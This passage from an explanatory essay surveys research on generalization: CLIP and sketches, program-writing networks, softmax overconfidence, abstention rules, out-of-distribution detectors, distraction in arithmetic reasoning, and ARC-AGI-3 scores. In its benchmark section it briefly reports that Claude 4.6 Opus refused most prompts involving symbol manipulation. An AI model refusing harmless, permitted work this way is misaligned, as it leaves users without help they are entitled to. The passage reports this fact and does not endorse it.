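However, the second experiment also provides evidence that classifiers don't strictly need examples of the same kind. CLIP scored 17.8% on renditions after training on photographs alone, while guessing would have scored at most 0.5%, since every rendition test had at least 200 possible answers. The researchers also added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs. The more photographs a model was trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The photographs had apparently taught it features that also work for drawings, and relatively few drawings were then enough for good results.

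### Sketches of cats and photographs of dogs

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) addressed the question about cats and dogs directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small versions of CLIP from scratch so they could control which objects appeared in which style. The styles were photographs, sketches, clip art, infographics, paintings and very simple doodles. The training data always included photographs of every object in the test. The researchers varied the rest of the training data and tested every model on the same sketches of certain objects.

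| Training data in addition to photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 27.1% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that included the tested objects | 44.3% |

In the fourth row, the cat-and-dog case, CLIP closed about 70% of the gap between the first row and the last without any added sketches of the tested objects. The seven points between the fourth row and the last show roughly how much those sketches add. CLIP could combine what it had learned about dogs from photographs and other styles with what it had learned about sketches from other objects. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this also explains why CLIP did so well in the 2023 experiment, though they add that other factors could have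 contributed.

The other sketches didn't help, though, when they showed objects that were possible answers in the test. Accuracy was 19.2% with photographs and 28.1% with the other styles as well, slightly lower than with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the network was learning a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a few dozen objects, a network can learn that a sketch always means one of those objects, and it will then be wrong about every sketch of anything else. The better results with sketches of unrelated objects support this explanation.

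CLIP almost completely failed to combine the doodle style with objects it had not seen drawn that way. When the training data included doodles of some objects, it classified 50.7% of new doodles of those objects correctly, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. The researchers first suspected the captions, because half of them mentioned the style and might have encouraged CLIP to treat doodles separately. Removing every mention of style made the final embeddings of doodles more like those of other pictures, but accuracy on doodles of the other objects fell to 0.7%.

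They then compared the parts of the network that mattered most for recognising the same object in different styles. Doodles shared fewer of these parts with the other styles than the other styles shared with one another. CLIP seems to have developed a partly separate way of processing doodles, which could not use what it had learned from photographs of the same objects. The comparison is correlational, but it suggests that examples of the right object and the right style aren't enough if the network doesn't process them in a common way.

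### When the distance is known exactly

When the training data consists of pictures from the web, researchers must estimate what it contains and how close it is to the test cases. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) avoids both problems by using a small artificial world in which every distance can be calculated. Its networks write programs instead of classifying pictures, but the question about closeness is the same.

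The programs are formulas with one input $x$ and up to six operations, such as addition, division, sine and logarithm. The researchers listed all of these programs and removed duplicates and invalid ones, which left about 7 million. Each network received 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden program and had to write a program that reproduced them all.

Two programs can be close in structure, meaning they contain similar arrangements of operations, or in behaviour, meaning their graphs have similar shapes. For example, $x\times x$ and $x\times x\times x/x$ have the same graph wherever both are defined, but their structures differ. For each kind of distance, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of the whole set of programs and drew a boundary around the 80% of programs closest to it. They trained networks only on programs inside the boundary, then tested them on new programs from inside and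 outside.

| What was new outside the boundary | Solved inside | Solved outside |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

New behaviour did not affect the success rate, but new structure reduced it by 30%. Allowing ten attempts per problem raised the success rates to 41.6% for familiar structures and 30.5% for new ones, leaving a similar gap. The networks could produce a graph unlike any in training from familiar arrangements of operations, but they had more trouble when the arrangement was new.

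The programs outside the boundary may be harder than those inside, which could explain part of the structural drop. Kempf and colleagues avoided this confound by using the same test sketches throughout. The networks still solved 13% of the structurally new problems, so unfamiliar structure made success less likely but not impossible.

The composition of the training data had a large effect. Voigt and colleagues chose a million training programs in three ways, to vary behaviour, structure or both. They also made one test set in each of these ways.

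| Training programs chosen to vary | Both | Behaviour | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The columns give the success rate on each test set. Networks trained for variety in behaviour were by far the best on the matching behaviour test but scored only about 10% on the others. Training on both kinds of variety raised those scores to about 19% but lowered the behaviour score by more than 11 points. Narrow training may therefore work better for someone who knows exactly which cases a system will handle, but broad training helps with unexpected ones.

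When the test set was chosen in a different way from the training set, the problems the networks solved were on average closer to a training program than the ones they failed. With the most varied training set and a test set chosen in the same way, solved and failed problems were equally close to the training data. Voigt and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training set, which gives almost every test problem close neighbours.

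Larger networks did better in every condition, but the gains were log-linear, so accuracy rose by a constant amount each time computation was multiplied by a constant factor. If, hypothetically, ten times as much computation added five percentage points, adding 20 points would take 10,000 times as much. Scaling up also didn't close the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar structures. However, these networks had at most eight layers and wrote each program directly, without the intermediate reasoning that current models use on unfamiliar problems, so we can't assume the gap is the same size in those models.

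### Covering the space

Variety in training may make up for the lack of a close counterpart, and two groups studied how much is needed in a setting simple enough to analyse. A transformer receives a series of examples that follow a hidden rule, such as $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and must predict $y$ for a new input. Each choice of the weights $(w_1,w_2)$ is a separate task, which the transformer has to infer from the examples.

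*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simplified one-layer transformer makes larger errors as the angle between a new task and its training tasks grows. Suppose each task is to compute $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $w_2$ is 0 in every training task. The network then learns to fit only rules that use $x_1$. If a new task has weights (3, 4), the network can recover $3x_1$ but misses $4x_2$.

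Now suppose that half the training tasks use only the first input and the other half use only the second. Kwon and colleagues prove that the network can still handle (3, 4), or any other combination, to any desired accuracy if it gets enough examples of the task. The new task lies in the span of the training tasks, meaning it is a sum of multiples of them. In experiments, a larger GPT-2-type transformer behaved the same way.

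A model can succeed on cases far from any training example, but training examples that span the space of tasks aren't always enough. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained ten-layer transformers on tasks with ten weights. They treated each task as a point on a sphere, trained on tasks from a cap around one pole, and tested on the rest. Even a tiny cap contains enough different directions to span the whole space, but networks trained on small caps failed outside them. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole, networks did well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where the closest training task was more than 50 degrees away.

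Training on a cap of 120 degrees was enough, but in ten dimensions such a cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, not two-thirds. So the networks needed no training tasks close to the one in hand, but needed them from nearly everywhere else. Networks trained on smaller caps needed fewer examples to solve tasks from inside their own cap, because they only had to distinguish between rules of a familiar type.

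### What "close" has to mean

Classifiers benefit from close training examples but don't need them, if "close" means a near-copy or even the same object in the same style. A more defensible claim is that the training data must cover the parts of a case, such as the object and the style, and that the network must have learned to combine them. This claim fits the sketches and the doodles, and also the programs if arrangements of operations count as parts. On this view, closeness is a matter of degree, since CLIP recognised some drawings after training on photographs alone.

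The best vision models may need even less similarity between training examples and new cases. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that older tests of unfamiliar pictures use blur, noise and similar faults, which are common in web pictures. So they designed six artificial distortions that should hardly ever occur there. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The new test was about 70 from the web data on a standard measure of distance between picture collections, compared with about 40 for the old test.

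Average accuracy across 58 models was much lower than on the old test, as one would expect if the models had relied on familiar distortions. But the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory, despite having seen few, if any, examples of such distortions. The distorted photographs still showed familiar objects, so this change may be easier to cope with than a new way of depicting them. Still, the result is evidence that classifiers don't strictly need to be familiar with the style.

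There may be no way to tell in advance whether a new case is close to the training examples in the relevant sense. Nearest-neighbour similarity can be calculated from just the picture and the training data, but it can be a poor guide. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) further trained CLIP-based models on pictures in several styles, then tested them on a style left out of that further training. Similarity to the closest picture in CLIP's original data predicted the models' accuracy only weakly.

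The match between CLIP's embedding of the picture and its embedding of the correct label, measured before the further training, predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy could be almost zero when the match was poor and was nearly perfect when it was good. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that similar training pictures help only if the model learned them well. But calculating this match requires the correct label, which isn't available for a new case. The label-free measure can be calculated without it, but a high score may only mean that the training data contained a similar picture that the model never learned to recognise.

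## What does a classifier do with a case far from its data?

When the cow and camel classifier has to label a llama, it may give "camel" a probability of 99%, even though its training data contained no llamas. This can happen because of how a network computes probabilities.

### From scores to probabilities

A network first gives each category a score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If there are $K$ categories and $f_k(x)$ is the score of category $k$, its probability is

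$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The network's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. With two categories, it equals $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the higher and lower scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

Suppose a classifier scores a clear photograph of a camel 10 for "camel" and 5 for "cow", and a photograph of a llama 1 and −4. The llama fits both categories much worse, but softmax calculates confidence only from the differences between scores. The difference is 5 for both photographs, so the classifier's confidence in "camel" is 99.3% for both.

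### Scaling an input up

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier's confidence can approach certainty as an input moves away from the data. The proof covers networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each.

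Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a larger and larger factor moves it away in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter a last one and stay there. In that region every score changes at a constant rate, and the one that rises fastest gets further and further ahead.

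If two categories' scores differ by 1 and the constant terms are negligible, the confidence is 73%. Making the input five times as large raises the difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. Doubling that input raises the confidence to 99.995%. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence tends to 100% as the input grows in almost any direction, as long as no two categories' scores have the same rates of change within a region.

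The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, since a pixel can't exceed full brightness, so the researchers also tested the method on images. They multiplied random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images. The network was less confident on ordinary unfamiliar pictures, averaging 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories, compared with 94.9% on its own test pictures.

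Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them. Average confidence on the house numbers fell to 26.3%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. But confidence stayed at 76.4% on the unfamiliar pictures that most resembled the familiar ones, the photographs of other animals and objects in CIFAR-100.

### Drifting towards an average guess

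Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant that is close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data, so ten equally common labels would get 10% each.

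The researchers found this drift across eight datasets, mostly of pictures but including product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish those inputs from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant guess. They kept only the reviews the network got wrong, which may exaggerate the trend for reviews, but the trend also appears in the picture datasets.

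Their explanation is that the later layers of a trained network respond strongly only to the few directions that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with these directions, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and together these constants produce something close to the average guess.

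An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a network's two scores differ by 5 times the input's overlap with one learned direction. A typical training photograph has an overlap of 1, so the scores differ by 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. A sketch of the same animal has an overlap of only 0.2, so the scores differ by 1 and the confidence is 73%, closer to the average guess of 50%. Multiplying every number in the sketch by 5 brings the overlap back to 1 and the confidence back to 99.3%. The change in style turned the input away from the learned direction but left some overlap, which scaling then multiplied.

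Real pictures stay within a fixed range of brightness, so Kang and colleagues' result is usually the better guide to them, but it has exceptions. Adversarial examples produced stronger signals than ordinary inputs and moved the outputs further from the average guess. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, adding speckled noise raised the estimates instead of moving them towards the average. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input can still produce a strong response when it contains a feature the network relies on.

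### When to abstain

Abstention means declining to give a verdict and passing the case to someone else. The standard rule for when to do this is Chow's rule, which Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) set out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost $c$, where $c$ is less than 0.5. If the most probable label has probability $p$ of being right, giving that label costs $1-p$ on average. The classifier should therefore give a verdict only if

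$$1-p\le c,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p\ge 1-c$$

Answering and abstaining have the same expected loss when the probability of a correct answer is exactly $1-c$. If one error is as bad as ten abstentions, $c$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

No other rule has a lower average loss if $p$ is the true probability, but a network only estimates $p$. Suppose its confidence is 99.3% on a group of unfamiliar photographs that it classifies correctly only half the time. That confidence implies an average loss of 0.007 per verdict, but the actual average is 0.5, five times the loss from abstaining. The network would still give verdicts on these photographs, because its confidence is above the threshold of 0.9, and raising the threshold to 0.99 would not change this.

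A classifier that drifts towards the average guess on unfamiliar cases can still pass the confidence threshold. In the pneumonia study, only 1.2% of the scans from the National Institutes of Health were labelled as pneumonia. If a network trained on those scans fell back on the average, it would give "no pneumonia" a probability of 98.8% and pass the threshold on a scan it could not interpret.

Kang and colleagues got better behaviour by training a network to predict the reward for each possible action. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common categories, a label chosen without looking at the picture earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. A network that predicts these average rewards for unfamiliar pictures will therefore abstain. The trained network did abstain more often as the pictures became less familiar. A standard classifier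 never abstained, but the comparison favours the new method because the standard classifier had no confidence threshold and always chose its most probable label.

Thresholds can also fail badly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated cloud to satellite images and tested classifiers built on 16 pre-trained networks. Under the heaviest cloud, the classifiers still gave a verdict in nearly every case, although their mean accuracy had fallen to 15%. Two common corrections, averaging several models and temperature scaling (which divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-back data), could not make up for the effect of the cloud. A third method roughly halved the mismatch between confidence and accuracy under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

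Temperature scaling can make a classifier's confidence more accurate on average, but it does little to change how the classifier ranks cases by confidence. Abstention depends on that ranking, because the classifier abstains on the cases with the lowest confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared real classifiers with an ideal one that always abstains on its errors first. The gap widened as the shift from the training data grew, and temperature scaling didn't close it.

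### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also try to detect an unfamiliar input before accepting the classifier's verdict. The simplest detector flags an input when even its most probable class has a low probability. Another measures the distance from the input to its nearest training examples, usually in the space of features that a network has learned. A third uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on familiar inputs often rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

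Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, combined all three measures into one score, SAGE, which is low when an input looks unusual compared with the training data. On handwritten digits, the average score was 0.441 for ordinary test images and 0.075 for images the researchers had distorted. An image that looked normal on one measure could still look unusual on another. The classifier was fully confident about some images of pure noise, but those images were far from the training examples and had high reconstruction error. Blurred photographs had lower reconstruction error than the originals, but they were further from the training examples and the classifier was less confident about them.

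Skipping images with a SAGE score below 0.05 also helped a separate digit classifier. Its F1 score on distorted images, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.76 to 0.90. But most distorted images had SAGE scores close to zero, so the higher F1 score covers only the minority that the classifier didn't skip. The method also failed on what the researchers call imposters, such as a 5 that looks like a 2 when flipped upside down. They removed these images from the later analysis.

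Some methods try to predict, without labels, how accurate a classifier will be on a batch of new cases. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with their true ranking. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial faults such as blur, but none was effective on wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

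The methods did worst where the models relied on spurious features. Only one was effective on waterbirds photographed on land, and none on blond men in the celebrity photographs. Models trained in the ordinary way relied on gender and tended to label these men "not blond" with high confidence. Confidence is a poor warning of error when the same spurious feature causes both. On the waterbirds, one method's ranking of the models had a correlation of −0.96 with the true ranking, so it put them in nearly reverse order.

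### How good are current detectors?

Researchers usually test detectors of unfamiliar cases by training a network on one collection of pictures, then mixing in pictures from another. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, distinguishes near cases, which resemble the training data, from far ones, which are clearly different. The table gives the AUC for two detectors. Its last column gives the share of one group (familiar or unfamiliar) that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set so that it classifies 95% of the other group correctly.

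| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Detector | AUC | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | Maximum probability | 0.880 | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | Maximum probability | 0.907 | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | Maximum probability | 0.803 | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | Maximum probability | 0.778 | 58.7% |
| ImageNet | Near (objects outside its categories) | Vision-language model | 0.842 | 60.9% |
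| ImageNet | Far (textures) | Vision-language model | 0.967 | 18.2% |

In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a vision-language detector separated CIFAR-10 pictures perfectly from handwritten digits, so some far cases are now easy. Near cases are still hard for it. On CIFAR-100, maximum probability did slightly worse on far pictures than on near ones (*AOE*, 2026), which suggests that it doesn't simply measure distance from the data.

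*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network has low confidence when no label clearly fits best, but this also happens with familiar, ambiguous inputs, such as moral dilemmas that divide people. Distance from the training data measures how unusual an input's features are, but the network has learned only the features it needed for its own categories, so this measure may miss what makes the input unfamiliar.

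A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks illustrates the second problem. Detecting pictures of dogs by distance gave an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave dogs much the same features as cats. Larger networks trained on ImageNet had a milder form of the problem. Even a detector trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures could not fully separate the two using these networks' features.

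Choosing the most useful features for a particular set of unfamiliar pictures improved detection by more than ten points on average. But the best features for one set could make detection worse on another, and engineers don't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

### What no detector can learn

Classifiers fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs partly because of a mathematical limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and a detector can't reliably classify an input that could be either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can be impossible even when the two don't overlap and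 the detector can use as many familiar examples as each problem requires.

Suppose each case is a single number and the training examples are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. A new case of 0.5 could be familiar, if familiar cases lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or unfamiliar, if they skip 0.5. More examples would make the gaps smaller but would never remove them all.

The problem becomes solvable if unfamiliar cases always keep a minimum distance from familiar ones. If that distance is 0.2, then 0.5 must be familiar, because it is only 0.1 from a training example. A detector can accept everything within 0.2 of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar case, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work reasonably well in practice because real data and standard tests often have properties like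 this. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable for pictures that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style. This fits the better results on far cases.

Another way around the limit is to let the classifier abstain on some cases. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes theoretical work in which such a classifier can have guarantees under arbitrary shifts in the data. But it may have to abstain on many of the cases for which people wanted its help.

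### Ordinary words, new question

The hardest case for all these methods is an input that looks ordinary but raises a new question. Suppose a classifier has learned from thousands of short descriptions of acts, and nearly all those about keeping a promise are labelled "acceptable". It then receives "She kept her promise to him after he begged her to break it". The words are common, the sentence is close to many training examples, and an autoencoder would reconstruct it accurately. The classifier's confidence could easily be 99%. But if no training example involved someone who no longer wanted the promise kept, the labels don't determine whether that matters.

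A minimum distance would help only if it applied to the difference that matters. The sentence about the promise is worded much like the familiar cases, just as an upside-down 5 looks like a 2. To catch it, a detector would need a feature for whether the other person still wants the promise kept. If that never affected a label in training, learning it would not have improved the classifier's accuracy there, just as learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat would not have helped the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

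## Do reasoning models escape the problem?

The classifiers described so far go straight from an input to a verdict. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can use those steps to work out which details of a case matter. In the case of the woman who kept her promise after the other person begged her to break it, the model might first determine whom the promise was meant to benefit. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on mathematics and puzzles, where people agree on the right answers.

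### One irrelevant sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added an irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys soap. Each bar costs 8 dollars and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs 48 dollars. The added sentence said that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. A language model then answered 96 dollars with one style of prompt and 960 dollars with another, which led it to apply the neighbour's ten months to Maria's soap.

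When prompted to work step by step, the main model in the study solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence added. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on an unrelated one, such as someone's shoe size.

| Method | Altered problems solved | Original problems solved in every altered version |
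|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 72.4% | 6% |
| With an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15% |
| Majority vote over 20 step-by-step answers | 88.1% | 30% |
| Splitting into smaller questions, with a majority vote | 93.4% | 45% |

The last column is a strict test because a method had to solve all of a problem's roughly 40 altered versions. If errors fell at random, a method that was right 93.4% of the time would solve every version of only about 7% of the problems. The actual figure was 45%, so the errors were concentrated in particular problems.

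Mirzadeh and colleagues followed in 2024 with the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) lists it among several later tests of the same weakness, and cites work that attributes the weakness to shallow dependence on particular words. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that distractors affected both the steps a model chose and its arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even on problems unlike those in training.

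Reasoning models do better on these tests, but small ones still lose accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant information to arithmetic problems in Bangla. Standard models lost up to 40.7 percentage points of accuracy, while models trained to reason lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points and wrote about five times as much text.

The leading models of early 2026 were much steadier on a related test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the presentation of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, mostly by rearranging the text. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while open models, whose weights can be downloaded, lost far more. When the text ran back and forth in horizontal lines, Gemini solved 99% of one set of problems and the open model Qwen3 solved 16%. When it ran vertically, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average,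 but it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, which is a different failure from being misled by a change in presentation.

Scrambled text is also harder to read, so attention to irrelevant material doesn't fully explain these losses. The benchmark didn't specifically test irrelevant sentences, and *DAGGER*'s results for reasoning models come from small models. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the weakness Shi and colleagues found has shrunk a good deal in the strongest models, though neither measures how much of it remains in late-2026 models.

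### Reasoning near the training data

A more general objection is that step-by-step reasoning works only on problems close to those in the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, support this with a theorem and a set of experiments. The theorem limits how badly a model can do on new questions:

$$R_{\text{test}}\ \le\ \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

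Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on new questions, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. $\Delta$ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss. Once $\Delta$ reaches 0.5, the second term alone equals $B$, which no loss can exceed. So for very unfamiliar questions, failure is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it, and the objection depends on the experiments.

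Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step. They got every answer right on the combinations they were trained on. When trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right.

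The models' written steps were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. In that test the steps were always correct, but the final answers were almost always wrong. In another test the models wrote the wrong steps because they used the two operations in the familiar order, but they always reached the right answer, since either order gives the same result.

Adding examples of the new combination, about 0.015% of the data, was enough for the models to learn it quickly. Two larger open models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, showed similar patterns after further training on these tasks.

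The experiments show that a model can write fluent steps without having learned a general method. However, training on only three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn how to combine operations in general. Voigt and colleagues' program-writing networks also did worse on unfamiliar structures, but more varied training improved their results on most unfamiliar test sets. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of commercial models are secret, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much a question differs from those data. Researchers can instead give those models problems designed to be unfamiliar.

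### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks do this with abstract puzzles. In the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but must discover without instructions what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games, and kept most of the games private. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them completed it the first time they encountered it.

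The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model scores roughly $(h/a)^2$ for that level, so a model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched people on the first of five levels and failed the rest would score 6.7% for that game.

In March 2026 the best of four leading models scored 0.50% on a test of learning unfamiliar games. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, although both did well on rearranged mathematics problems. Ignoring an unusual presentation and learning an unfamiliar game are evidently different abilities.

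The scores then rose very quickly. The table combines the Foundation's March result with figures from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also includes figures from ARC Prize's November announcement, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

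| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

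According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

These results rule out the strong claim that step-by-step reasoning fails as soon as a problem differs from the training examples. Someone could defend the claim by arguing that learning a new game is itself a familiar kind of task for these models, and that may well be true. But if "near the training distribution" includes games whose rules and goals the model has never seen, we can no longer use the claim to predict which new problems the model will fail on.

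### Data, attempts and checks

Broad training data is one possible reason for the improvement. The Foundation believes such data inflated scores on the two earlier versions of the benchmark. When Gemini 3 solved one of those puzzles, its reasoning referred to the colours by name, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the benchmark. Its training data apparently included many such puzzles. A developer can also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions that a program confirms.

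The private ARC-AGI-3 games make this harder because they are deliberately different from the public ones. But the format has been public since March, so developers could have trained their models on similar invented games. The training data is secret, so we cannot say how much such training contributed to Astra's scores.

Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights, so training data can't explain the improvement. They used a harness, which is software that organises how a model works on a task. It made Sol write each game's rules as a program, test that program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. The improvement is good evidence that checking helps, though part of it came from extra attempts, since the harness replayed with more reasoning any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

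Public games also let designers adjust a harness to games they have seen. The Foundation found that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Stronger evidence comes from the 2026 competition, which used private games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system scored 72.56% without an internet connection.

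Many attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can find the successful attempt by verifying every step of a formal proof, but a majority vote will often give a wrong answer. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the 20 samples included the right answer for 99.7% of the problems, but the majority vote was correct for only 88.1%.

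GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people, so blind trial and error can't explain its scores. It may still have considered many possibilities between moves, since the benchmark doesn't count possibilities, only actions. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, compared with 35.2% in the standard one. Keeping track of what it had already learned seems to have mattered more than long deliberation before each move.

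External checking was clearly not enough alone, since the March models got the same feedback from the games as Astra and failed almost completely. A model also has to form sensible hypotheses and remember which ones the game has ruled out. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open model tests its ideas with short runs of actions and records the confirmed rules and failed hypotheses. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices together.

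The explanations also overlap, because an exact checker can both produce training data and guide a model during a task. The Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate a field when they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on what is correct. Mathematics and deterministic games meet these conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't show how well the same models would learn a game that gave them no feedback on whether they had understood it.

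### Verdicts without a checker

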